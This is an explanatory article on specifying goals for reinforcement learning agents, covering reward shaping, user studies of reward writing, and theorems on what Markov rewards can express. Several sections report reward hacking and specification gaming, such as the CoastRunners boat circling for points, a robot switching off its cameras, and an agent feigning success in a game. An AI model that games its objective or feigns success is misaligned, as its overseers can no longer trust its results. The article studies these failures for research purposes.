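# Specifying goals for reinforcement learning agents beyond hand-designed reward functions

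## Reward functions and why designers look for alternatives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment such as a board game, a simulated building or a real road. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Agents trained this way have beaten champions at Go and poker, and developers use the same method to teach language models mathematics and programming.

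A reward function is the rule that turns events into rewards. Someone has to program it, even for a robot in the physical world (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020, *Reward Machines*). That person usually starts from a goal and then has to "reverse engineer" a reward that leads there (Edwards, 2018, *CfP*, a call for papers for a workshop on the problem). Translating a goal into a numerical reward goes wrong often enough that researchers have looked for other kinds of specification. A specification is any statement of what the agent should achieve, such as a reward function, a logical formula, a picture of the finished job, or a set of tests.

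### States, actions and return

In one test problem, an office robot must collect a cup of coffee and bring it to a desk without stepping on the plants. The task comes from Toro Icarte and colleagues, who represented an office as a grid of squares with a coffee machine, a mail room and decorations that break if the robot steps on them. Researchers still use it, including in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), where the decorations are plants, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026).

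At every step the robot is in a state, which consists of the square it stands on and whether it is carrying coffee. Its action is a move in one of four directions, which puts it in a new state and yields a reward. The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything about the past that affects what comes next. Likewise, a Markov reward depends only on the latest transition. The state has to include the coffee because otherwise a robot at the desk with a full cup would be in the same state as one there with nothing, and no Markov reward could distinguish between them.

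A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward at step *n* is worth γⁿ of its face value, so that

G = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

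Many textbooks leave the first reward undiscounted, which rescales every return by the same factor and doesn't change how they rank. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for the discount. It keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours getting rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals can be understood as maximising a sum of this kind.

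### The price of a plant

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for a delivery, the discount factor is 0.95, and there are two routes through the office. The shorter route takes 8 steps and crosses a plant at step 4. The longer route avoids the plants and takes 12 steps. The longer route's return is 10 × 0.95¹², about 5.40, regardless of the plant penalty. The shorter route's return is 10 × 0.95⁸, about 6.63, minus the plant penalty times 0.95⁴.

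| Penalty for stepping on a plant | Return, route over the plant | Return, clear route | Optimal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.63 | 5.40 | over the plant |
| 1 | 5.82 | 5.40 | over the plant |
| 2 | 5.01 | 5.40 | clear |

A robot that learns perfectly from a penalty of 1 tramples the plants, even though the designer included the penalty to protect them. The break-even penalty is 10 × (0.95⁸ − 0.95¹²) / 0.95⁴, or about 1.51. The designer would not know that figure in advance, because it depends on the lengths of both routes, which the robot is supposed to discover. It also depends on the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99 it falls to 0.38, and at 0.9 it rises to 2.26. If someone moves a filing cabinet so that the clear route takes 16 steps, the break-even penalty becomes 2.74, and the robot with the penalty of 2 goes back to walking on plants.

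A large enough penalty can keep an agent out of bad states when every action has a certain result, but when results depend on chance, there may be no penalty that works. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with two options. The first passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The second normally reaches the goal without touching a bad state, but with some probability the agent slips into one and stays there forever. The designer wants the best chance of reaching the goal without ever touching a bad state, so the second option is always right. With a discount of 0.8 and a reward of 1 at the goal, any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent choose it when the chance of slipping is 0.1, but no penalty does when the chance is 0.3. At that discount, a penalty repeated forever adds up to five times a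 single penalty, so a 0.3 chance of it averages one and a half penalties. The first option always incurs just one, so raising the penalty makes the second option look even worse by comparison.

Published reward functions contain similar mistakes, with higher stakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. For nine, they could compare the undiscounted return of a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score. Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score the same under each function. Even under the strictest function, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that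 crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where road safety standards hardly apply. The weights in the others were presumably good enough to get a simulated car moving, but that doesn't show that they penalize collisions appropriately.

Designers mostly find such weights by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward until the trained car looked satisfactory. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 experts surveyed had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

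### Two jobs for one number

Reward functions are hard to design partly because designers use one number for two purposes. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) draw on earlier work to explain that reward can define the task and can also supply the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn to solve it. For defining the task, Sutton and Barto's standard textbook recommends rewarding what the designer wants achieved, not how the agent achieves it. For an agent making deliveries in an office, that means a positive reward on delivery and a negative reward for each damaged plant.

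Such a reward is sparse, meaning it is zero at almost every step. An untrained robot that picks among four directions at random has a one in 65,536 chance of walking a given 8-step route, and about a one in 16.8 million chance of walking a given 12-step route. Until it happens to reach the desk with the coffee, it has no evidence that delivery earns a reward. Designers therefore tend to switch to a dense reward, which gives frequent signals along the way. Reward shaping is the practice of adding such signals to the reward that defines the task.

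Shaping can change the task. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every cup the robot picks up, and the robot can put a cup down and lift it again. From the machine, six steps from the desk, the robot can collect at most 7.35 by delivering. If it instead sets the cup down and lifts it again every second step forever, it collects 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + …, or 9.26, so the best policy under the new reward is to stay at the machine. Murphy gives a similar example from football, in which a player given a bonus for touching the ball learns to touch it over and over.

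A safe form of shaping exists. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the optimal policy stays the same if the added signal has the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the old state, a the action, s′ the new state and Φ, the potential, is any function that scores states. Give the robot a potential of 1 while it carries coffee and 0 otherwise. Lifting the cup now earns 0.95, and putting it down costs 1. If the second follows one step after the first, discounting reduces that cost to 0.95 and the pair cancels, so the loop at the machine pays nothing. Over a whole trajectory the terms cancel in the same way until only the potentials of the first and last states remain, and if every finished run ends at potential zero, shaping adds the same amount to all of them.

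In practice, designers often use shaping that the theorem does not cover. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that shaping frequently consists of plain bonuses for events, as in the built-in rewards of the cooking game Overcooked. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the middle of its lane. Of the eight such papers they studied closely, none separated the shaping from the true reward. One team reported that shaping made its racing car keep to the centre of the track where a faster line was available. Even shaping that meets the theorem's conditions preserves only the optimal policy of the reward it is added to. If it is added to a reward with a plant penalty of 1, the robot will learn to trample plants sooner.

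### Reward hacking and faulty specifications

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend, though some papers use the term more narrowly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out much of the research agenda, would count the trampled plant among "negative side effects", along with its own example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is faster. It uses "reward hacking" for cases like a robot that switches off its cameras so that it sees no mess. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for exploits during training and calls the same behaviour after release "specification gaming". Knox and colleagues dislike both terms because both imply that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a faulty reward.

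*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares a true reward, which captures what the designer cares about, with the proxy the designer actually wrote. The pair is hackable if the proxy ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way around. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is safe, because cleaning more rooms is always better. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy fails because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5 together. As with the plants, the proxy is safe only up to a threshold it doesn't include, which here is that the kitchen is worth no more than the other two rooms combined.

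Skalse and colleagues then proved that, once policies may include random choices, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all policies as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this makes nearly every reward anyone would write hackable, and calls for a threshold below which the result counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates that paper's alternative definition, which starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did.

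A case can meet the first definition but not the second. Suppose a plant is truly worth 2 but the designer wrote 1. The true and written rewards are a hackable pair in the first sense, because they rank the two routes in opposite orders. The trained robot walks over the plant and earns a true return of 5.01. This is also hacking in the second sense if the reference is a person steering the robot round the plants in 12 steps, for a true return of 5.40. It is not if the reference is an older robot that wandered round them in 20 steps, for 3.58, because the new robot damages plants but is fast enough to earn a higher true return. The second definition seems closer to how engineers judge a system, but whether a system meets it depends on what the system replaced.

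Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a plausible proxy ended badly in five of nine settings. In some of these, the true reward rose alongside the proxy and then abruptly collapsed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from researchers across machine learning, including one of an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. These anecdotes don't show how often the problem occurs, but they do show that it has persisted through several generations of systems, and Dharna and colleagues argue that it can get worse with the large models now in use.

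A specification can also be underspecified or overspecified. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) defines these terms for settings without chance. A specification is correct for a target behaviour if that behaviour is among the optimal ones, and misspecified otherwise. A correct specification is underspecified if some other behaviour is also optimal, and overspecified if it rules out all others but a smaller specification would have done so too. The plant penalty of 1 is a misspecification because the clear route is not optimal. If both routes took 12 steps and there were no penalty for plants, the reward would be underspecified, and the robot could take either route. A separate reward for each square of the clear route would be overspecified, and if someone opened a shorter path that also avoided the plants, the robot may have no reason to use it.

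### Four questions for any specification

Four questions apply to a hand-written reward and to any alternative: whether the method can express the task, whether people can write it correctly, whether an agent can learn from it, and whether optimising it produces the intended behaviour. Success on one guarantees little about the others. In the office example, a single number can express the task, since any penalty above 1.51 makes the clear route optimal, but a competent person could easily write 1. A reward of 10 for delivery alone is even easier to write, but a robot that optimises it better will walk over the plant more reliably.

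## How well people write goals and rewards by hand

The standard example of a failed reward comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race motorboats but earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score, which the company assumed would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

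One remedy is to have people state the outcome they want, such as "the boat has crossed the finish line", instead of assigning numerical rewards. However, the results of a 2025 study by Rani and colleagues on people without AI expertise didn't support the idea that goals are easier to specify than rewards. They say researchers often treat this idea as self-evident.

### Non-experts with facts and scores

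The study used three simulated tasks. In one, a robot moves a suitcase across a workspace. In another, a robot stacks blocks on a table. In the third, a self-driving car picks up a passenger, drops them off and keeps its battery charged. Six or seven true-or-false facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", describe the situation in each task. The agent has four or five actions, including one that ends the task.

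Participants watched a video of the machine at work and then wrote a specification to make it behave that way. To write a goal, they chose the facts that should be true at the end. To write a reward, they filled in a grid of facts against actions, where each entry was the score for taking that action while that fact was true. An entry of 50 for "exit the task" and "the robot is holding the suitcase" gives the robot 50 points for stopping with the suitcase in hand. If several facts are true at once, their scores are added. Fifteen people did all three tasks both ways, which produced 45 goals and 45 rewards.

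Rani and colleagues checked each goal by comparing it with the correct list of facts. They checked each reward by running value iteration, a standard algorithm that computes the optimal policy when the workings of the environment are known, and seeing whether the resulting behaviour matched the video. They later ran two smaller variants of the study.

| Study | People | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
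|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that show facts becoming false | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts alone, suitcase task only | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, 8 of 45 goals and 21 of 45 rewards were correct. The check was stricter for goals, which failed if they were missing a fact, whereas a reward passed even if it allowed other behaviours besides the intended one. Four of the 21 correct rewards allowed other behaviours. Counting those four as incorrect lowers the share of correct rewards to 38%, still about twice the share of correct goals.

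The most common mistake was to describe the steps of the task instead of its end, by listing facts that were true only partway through. For example, participants included "the robot is holding the suitcase" in the goal although the video ended with the suitcase on the floor. No behaviour can satisfy such a goal, because the robot can't be holding the suitcase and have put it down. The same mistake does less harm in a reward, which can score both picking up the suitcase and delivering it.

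For the first variant, Rani and colleagues added animations that showed which facts became false along the way, and the share of correct goals rose from 18% to 73%. Only five people took part, and the remaining gap between goals and rewards is a single specification, with 11 of 15 goals correct compared with 10 of 15 rewards. Still, such a large increase suggests that the first group struggled mostly with keeping track of the facts.

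The second variant let people score facts without reference to actions. Rani and colleagues concluded from the tie that scoring actions had made rewards easier to write. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that 67% of rewards were correct without actions, compared with 47% with them. The variant covered only one of the three tasks, so it probably can't settle the question.

Reading specifications was much easier than writing them. Another 15 people saw a correct goal or reward and had to pick the matching video out of three. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

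People nevertheless liked goals much better. On average, they took 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 to write a goal, and they rated the mental demand at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals. Most found goals easier (87%) and more intuitive (73%). They also rated their own performance higher with goals, even though they made more mistakes with them, so a designer who asks users which interface works for them may get the wrong answer.

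Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The samples are tiny, nothing in the tasks happens by chance, and the facts are few enough to list on one screen. The agents also could not get stuck in loops, which rules out the kind of failure seen in the boat race. A score for an intermediate step is harmless if the agent can collect it only once, but it ruined the task in the office example, where the robot could lift the cup repeatedly.

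Adding up scores can mislead researchers too. Rani and colleagues propose turning any correct goal into a correct reward by giving each goal fact the same positive score when the agent exits and giving everything else zero. But under their definition, an agent that exits with half the goal achieved gets half the points. Suppose the office robot should deliver both the mail and the coffee, and the coffee takes 14 steps longer. At a discount factor of 0.95, two points 14 steps from now are worth 0.98 points today, so the robot does better to exit with one point after delivering the mail. The method works when few steps remain, but not in general.

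A much larger study also found that people confused steps with goals. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 409 people programmed a simulated household robot to do jobs such as bringing coffee to someone in an unknown room. Each person used one of four methods. People wrote correct programs 72% of the time with step-by-step instructions, 68% with if-then rules, 60% with goals alone, and 51% when they listed the possible states and actions as well as the goals. Among those who wrote incorrect goal-only programs, 34% had listed a goal for every step of the job.

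Stating goals did work better for people than writing if-then rules on a task where the rules become unwieldy because a toy might be in any room. Ayalew and colleagues did not test numerical rewards. They offered three priority levels instead because they worried that users would struggle with numbers, as even experts do.

### Experts with four numbers to choose

The evidence on experts comes mainly from Booth and colleagues, who used a small game called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner of a grid and water in another, and the agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct one is easy to write,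 since it only has to give 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. The ten whose agents did best would get a $10 bonus. All the available algorithms could learn from the simple reward, but 97% of participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues used value iteration to check whether the optimal policy under each submitted reward avoided hunger as effectively as the optimal policy under the simple one. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. (The 47% for non-experts is a coincidence, as the tasks are too different to compare.) The task can be described in one sentence, but more than half of the experts failed to specify it, since the reward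 was supposed to work for any layout.

The main cause was that experts scored how good each situation is without considering how the scores add up over time. Five in six did this at some point. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for the reverse, and −1 for being both. This ranks the situations reasonably, but an agent that stays at the water and drinks at every step collects 0.3 each time, while a trip to the food risks thirst on the way at −1 a step. The optimal policy is therefore to keep drinking and never eat. Another participant explained this problem aloud but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. It failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

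Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can be overfit, meaning that it works well with the learning algorithm its designer used and badly with others. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions under different settings and ranked the rewards in each setting by how well the agents avoided hunger. The rankings barely agreed. Their rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

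Some of that disagreement is expected, because several comparisons changed the discount factor, which can change which policy is optimal, as it did with the plants. But the correlation was still just 0.11 in a comparison that changed only the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates and does not change the task. Across four different algorithms, the rankings of 107 rewards that participants had written correlated at between −0.08 and 0.25. One of these rewards produced about 232,000 steps without hunger out of a million with one algorithm, but 107 with another.

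Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had overfit by the study's measure, meaning they had discarded a reward that clearly outperformed their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This measure is fairly lenient, since any earlier attempt could beat the final one with any of the three, but some of the gaps were enormous. One participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm for one that scored about 1,000.

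Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the agent learn. They also suggest that more structure might help designers, and name reward machines, which break a task into stages, as a candidate. Rani and colleagues name the same candidate.

### Published rewards for driving

Researchers writing rewards for published papers have far more than an hour, but the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed were not obviously better. Seven of them scored a crash above staying parked, including one from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. That reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so wrecking the car lowers the reward by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Knox and colleagues estimate that, on a one-kilometre route, the return is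 1,003 for completing the drive, 501 for crashing halfway, and 0 for staying parked.

Only two of the nine rewards ranked the crash below staying parked. Their break-even crash rates come from solving for *p*, the probability of success:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

One of the two reward functions was for crossing an intersection. It gave −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. The return is −1 for staying parked until time runs out, 0.8 for crossing successfully and −10.1 for crashing, so *p* is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. Under this reward, a car that crashes on one crossing in seven scores higher on average than one that never sets off.

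One argument for lenient penalties is that an agent that cannot yet drive may correctly learn from a harsh penalty that it should not move, and then never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues respond that designers could start with a small penalty, acknowledge that it is shaping, and raise it to its true value as the agent's driving improves. They leave testing this to future work.

Choosing what a reward function should measure is difficult, even before choosing the weights. If the reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway scores the same on average as a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car for commuting.

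Knox and colleagues found no loophole in these papers as blatant as the boat's, perhaps because designers who work by trial and error notice such behaviour and adjust the reward to remove it. Less visible errors can survive that process, and readers would have had trouble finding them because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors.

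### Checking a reward before training

Recent user studies have turned comparisons like the one between crashing and staying parked into a tool. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how far a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories. If there are no ties, it is

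(P − Q) / (P + Q),

where P is the number of pairs that the reward ranks as the person does and Q the number it ranks the other way. A reward that agrees on 12 pairs out of 15 scores 0.6. Designers can compute this without training an agent. When 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty, access to the coefficient raised their success rate at picking rewards that trained good agents by 41%.

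Writing a reward function is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Participants saw 15 pairs of video clips, which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and the return their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

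Agents trained on the final rewards of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five participants. That 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which with five people is possible only if one person's agents succeeded nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. So four out of five qualified practitioners wrote rewards that failed, even with feedback on every pair. The coefficient only summarises information the participants already had, so the size of its effect is surprising. The result comes from 11 people and needs repeating. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average and those without it 50 times.

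Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program fit the reward to the preferences directly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) does something similar for non-experts. It helps a person break a task into objectives and find measurable outcomes for each, then sets the weights from the person's answers about which outcomes they prefer. Language models can also draft a reward from a plain instruction, though Rani and colleagues doubt that such instructions always contain enough information. With any of these methods, someone still has to mention everything that matters, because fitting can't give a weight to something nobody listed, such as the plants.

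## What a reward number can and cannot express

A designer who avoids the earlier mistakes of forgetting a fact, misjudging a weight or mistaking a step for the goal can still fail if no reward function exists for the task. Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising a sum of rewards, implies that one always exists. The hypothesis has been proved for goals defined as preferences that meet five conditions, but it is false if any set of behaviours can count as a goal, since even a world with two states and two actions provides a counterexample.

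### Tasks that no reward matches

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to an agent, Bob, through rewards. They define a task in three ways. It can be a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable. It can be an ordering of policies, such as from excellent to tolerable to terrible. Or it can be an ordering of trajectories, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least get halfway in under twenty". A reward function expresses the task if the returns it produces, measured from the starting state, match Alice's ranking. For each definition, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward function that expresses them.

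Their example has two states and two actions. As an illustration, suppose that a robot shuttles forever between a hall and a kitchen, and that a plant stands in the doorway. From either room the robot can water the plant or pass it by. There are four deterministic policies, one for each combination of an action in the hall and an action in the kitchen. Whatever the robot does, it visits the same rooms at the same times, so its return is a part earned in the hall plus a part earned in the kitchen. Call these parts H and K, with a subscript for watering or passing. Then

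V(water, water) + V(pass, pass) = H_w + K_w + H_p + K_p = V(water, pass) + V(pass, water).

Suppose the plant needs water at least once a round, so every policy is acceptable except passing in both rooms. If Alice wants the three acceptable policies to be equally good, they must all have the same return, v. The equation then becomes v + V(pass, pass) = 2v, so the policy that never waters the plant also earns v. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the fourth optimal too.

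Alice can avoid this problem by requiring only that the acceptable policies earn more than the unacceptable one. A reward of 1 per watering is then enough. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the robot starting in the hall, watering in both rooms earns 9, watering only in the hall 4.74, watering only in the kitchen 4.26, and never watering 0. The trained robot will always water in both rooms, but Alice said she didn't mind that.

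Now suppose two waterings a round drown the plant, so it needs exactly one. Both acceptable policies must earn more than both unacceptable ones, so the acceptable pair must have the larger sum. But the equation makes the two sums equal, so no reward can express this task, whatever the discount factor. Abel and colleagues mention a similar task on a grid, where a robot may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. Four policies do that, and no Markov reward ranks all four above the rest.

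A reward can't express these tasks because the state lacks information they depend on. Whether the robot should water the plant from the kitchen depends on what it did in the hall, which isn't part of the state. If the state included the robot's last action, Alice could give a reward of 1 for doing the opposite of last time. The office robot's state had to include the coffee for the same reason.

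Alice can check by computer whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state. With the rewards as unknowns, each of Alice's demands is a linear equation or inequality, and standard software can solve them together. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm requires all of them to have the same return. It also requires that return to exceed the return of every neighbour by at least some margin, where a neighbour is an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. The algorithm then makes the margin as large as possible. If the largest margin is positive, the solution is a reward function that works, and otherwise none exists. Checking neighbours is enough because any policy can be improved one state at a time until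 it is optimal. An unacceptable policy improved this way must become a neighbour before it becomes acceptable, so its return can't be higher than that neighbour's.

The test runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, but that input includes Alice's list of policies, and a world with ten states and four actions has more than a million deterministic ones. She also needs a complete model of the environment. If she can use only a limited set of reward values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two buildings but no single reward that works in both.

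Abel and colleagues also ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and more were when the acceptable policies had less in common. The counterexamples are therefore not isolated oddities, but people's goals are hardly random sets of policies, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real designer would run into one. A later overview, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), overstates the theorem by restating it as if every finite environment contained an inexpressible task. A world with one state doesn't, because Alice can always reward the acceptable actions and nothing else.

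### Five conditions for a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) object in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a list of acceptable policies leaves the agent little to work out, because the designer has already decided how it should behave. They define a goal by outcomes instead, as a preference between histories (everything the agent has observed and done) and between gambles over histories. Someone with such a goal prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, they always prefer the gamble over histories that the first policy has produced. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a preference matches a Markov reward if and only if it satisfies five axioms.

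Four of the axioms come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Completeness means that for any two gambles, Alice either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if she prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, she prefers coffee to water. Independence means that if she prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers a coin flip between coffee and juice to a coin flip between tea and juice. Continuity means that if she ranks coffee above tea and tea above nothing, some gamble between coffee and nothing is as good to her as a guaranteed cup of tea.

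If someone's preferences satisfy these four axioms, every history can be given a single score, called its utility, so that they always prefer the gamble with the higher average score. Alice could turn utility into a reward by giving the agent, at each step, the change in the utility of its history so far. But she might need to remember the whole history to calculate that change, and a Markov reward can depend only on the latest step.

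The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. Under this axiom, adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ from 0 to 1. The step can weaken or erase the preference but can't reverse it. Since a preference has no built-in units, Bowling and colleagues express this through gambles. When γ is 1, Alice must be indifferent between a coin flip that gives either history A with an extra step in front or history B unchanged, and one that gives either A unchanged or B with the extra step in front. Her chance of getting the extra step is the same either way, and she doesn't care which history it delays.

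Write u for utility, t for a step and t·h for history h with t in front of it. In terms of utility, the axiom says

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).

If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, and r(t) is the utility of the step on its own, this becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

which is the usual rule for adding up discounted rewards, with the first reward undiscounted. Suppose that delivering coffee has a utility of 10 and delivering mail a utility of 6, and that waiting for the lift has a reward of −1 and a γ of 0.9. Waiting and then delivering coffee is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10, or 8, and waiting and then delivering mail is worth 4.4. The gap has shrunk from 4 to 3.6, nine-tenths of what it was.

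In this formula, γ can differ from step to step, whereas a standard MDP has one discount factor throughout. If the robot shuts down for good, for example, γ is 0 and nothing afterwards counts. The theorem supports a slightly looser version of the reward hypothesis than the one most algorithms assume. Silviu Pitis argued in 2019 that a fixed discount factor can't capture every preference that people would consider rational. In 2022, Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh proposed an axiom under which adding the same opening to two histories never changes which is better. Bowling and colleagues show that, given their first four axioms, this axiom is equivalent to a version of their fifth that allows γ to exceed 1. They also formalised their theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and give an algorithm that builds the reward and the discount from a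 preference.

The plant that needs exactly one watering violates the fifth axiom. If the robot waters it from the hall, Alice wants the robot to pass by in the kitchen, but if the robot passes by in the hall, she wants it to water the plant from the kitchen. The axiom allows the hall action to shrink her preference between the two kitchen actions, but not to reverse it. Alice's wish isn't irrational, and the violation disappears if the state records whether the plant has been watered.

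### Reasonable goals that break the axioms

Of the other four axioms, transitivity excludes only circular preferences, which Bowling and colleagues consider incoherent. Each of the remaining three excludes something that a sensible person might want. Completeness excludes values that have no common measure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) takes up the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that happiness and justice may be such values. Being unable to compare two jobs differs from being indifferent between them, because an extra pound a year for one job would settle the choice only for someone who was indifferent. A designer who tries to serve several people with conflicting values may well be unable to compare the options.

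Independence rules out some limits on risk. Suppose an office robot should deliver as many cups of coffee as it can while breaking at most one plant a day on average. On a careful day it delivers 5 cups and breaks 1 plant, and on a rushed day it delivers 9 cups and breaks 2 plants. The careful day is better because the rushed day exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot flips a coin each morning and stays in its cupboard on heads, delivering and breaking nothing. If it rushes on tails, it breaks 1 plant a day on average, which is within the limit, and delivers 4.5 cups, compared with 2.5 if it is careful. Rushing is now better, but independence requires the preference between careful and rushed days to stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of staying in the cupboard.

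| Plan | Average cups | Average plants broken | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful every day | 5 | 1 | yes |
| Rushed every day | 9 | 2 | no |
| Coin flip between careful and cupboard | 2.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Coin flip between rushed and cupboard | 4.5 | 1 | yes |

With the coin flip, rushing is better. Adding the same chance of a day off to both plans has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Engineers call problems with this kind of limit constrained MDPs, and Bowling and colleagues show that they can violate both independence and continuity. Such limits are common in practice, since a regulator is more likely to set a maximum accident rate than a penalty for each accident.

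Continuity rules out strict priorities, which theorists call lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Suppose Alice wants the robot never to injure anyone and, among equally safe policies, to deliver coffee quickly. She prefers fast coffee to slow coffee, and slow coffee to an injury. Continuity requires some gamble between fast coffee and an injury to be exactly as good as certain slow coffee. No such gamble exists for Alice, because she considers any chance of injury worse than slow coffee. For a finite list of policies, a large enough penalty for injury still reproduces her ranking. But to choose that penalty, she would need to know the smallest difference in injury risk between any two policies on the list, much as the designer in the first example needed to know the length of both routes to set the penalty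 for a plant.

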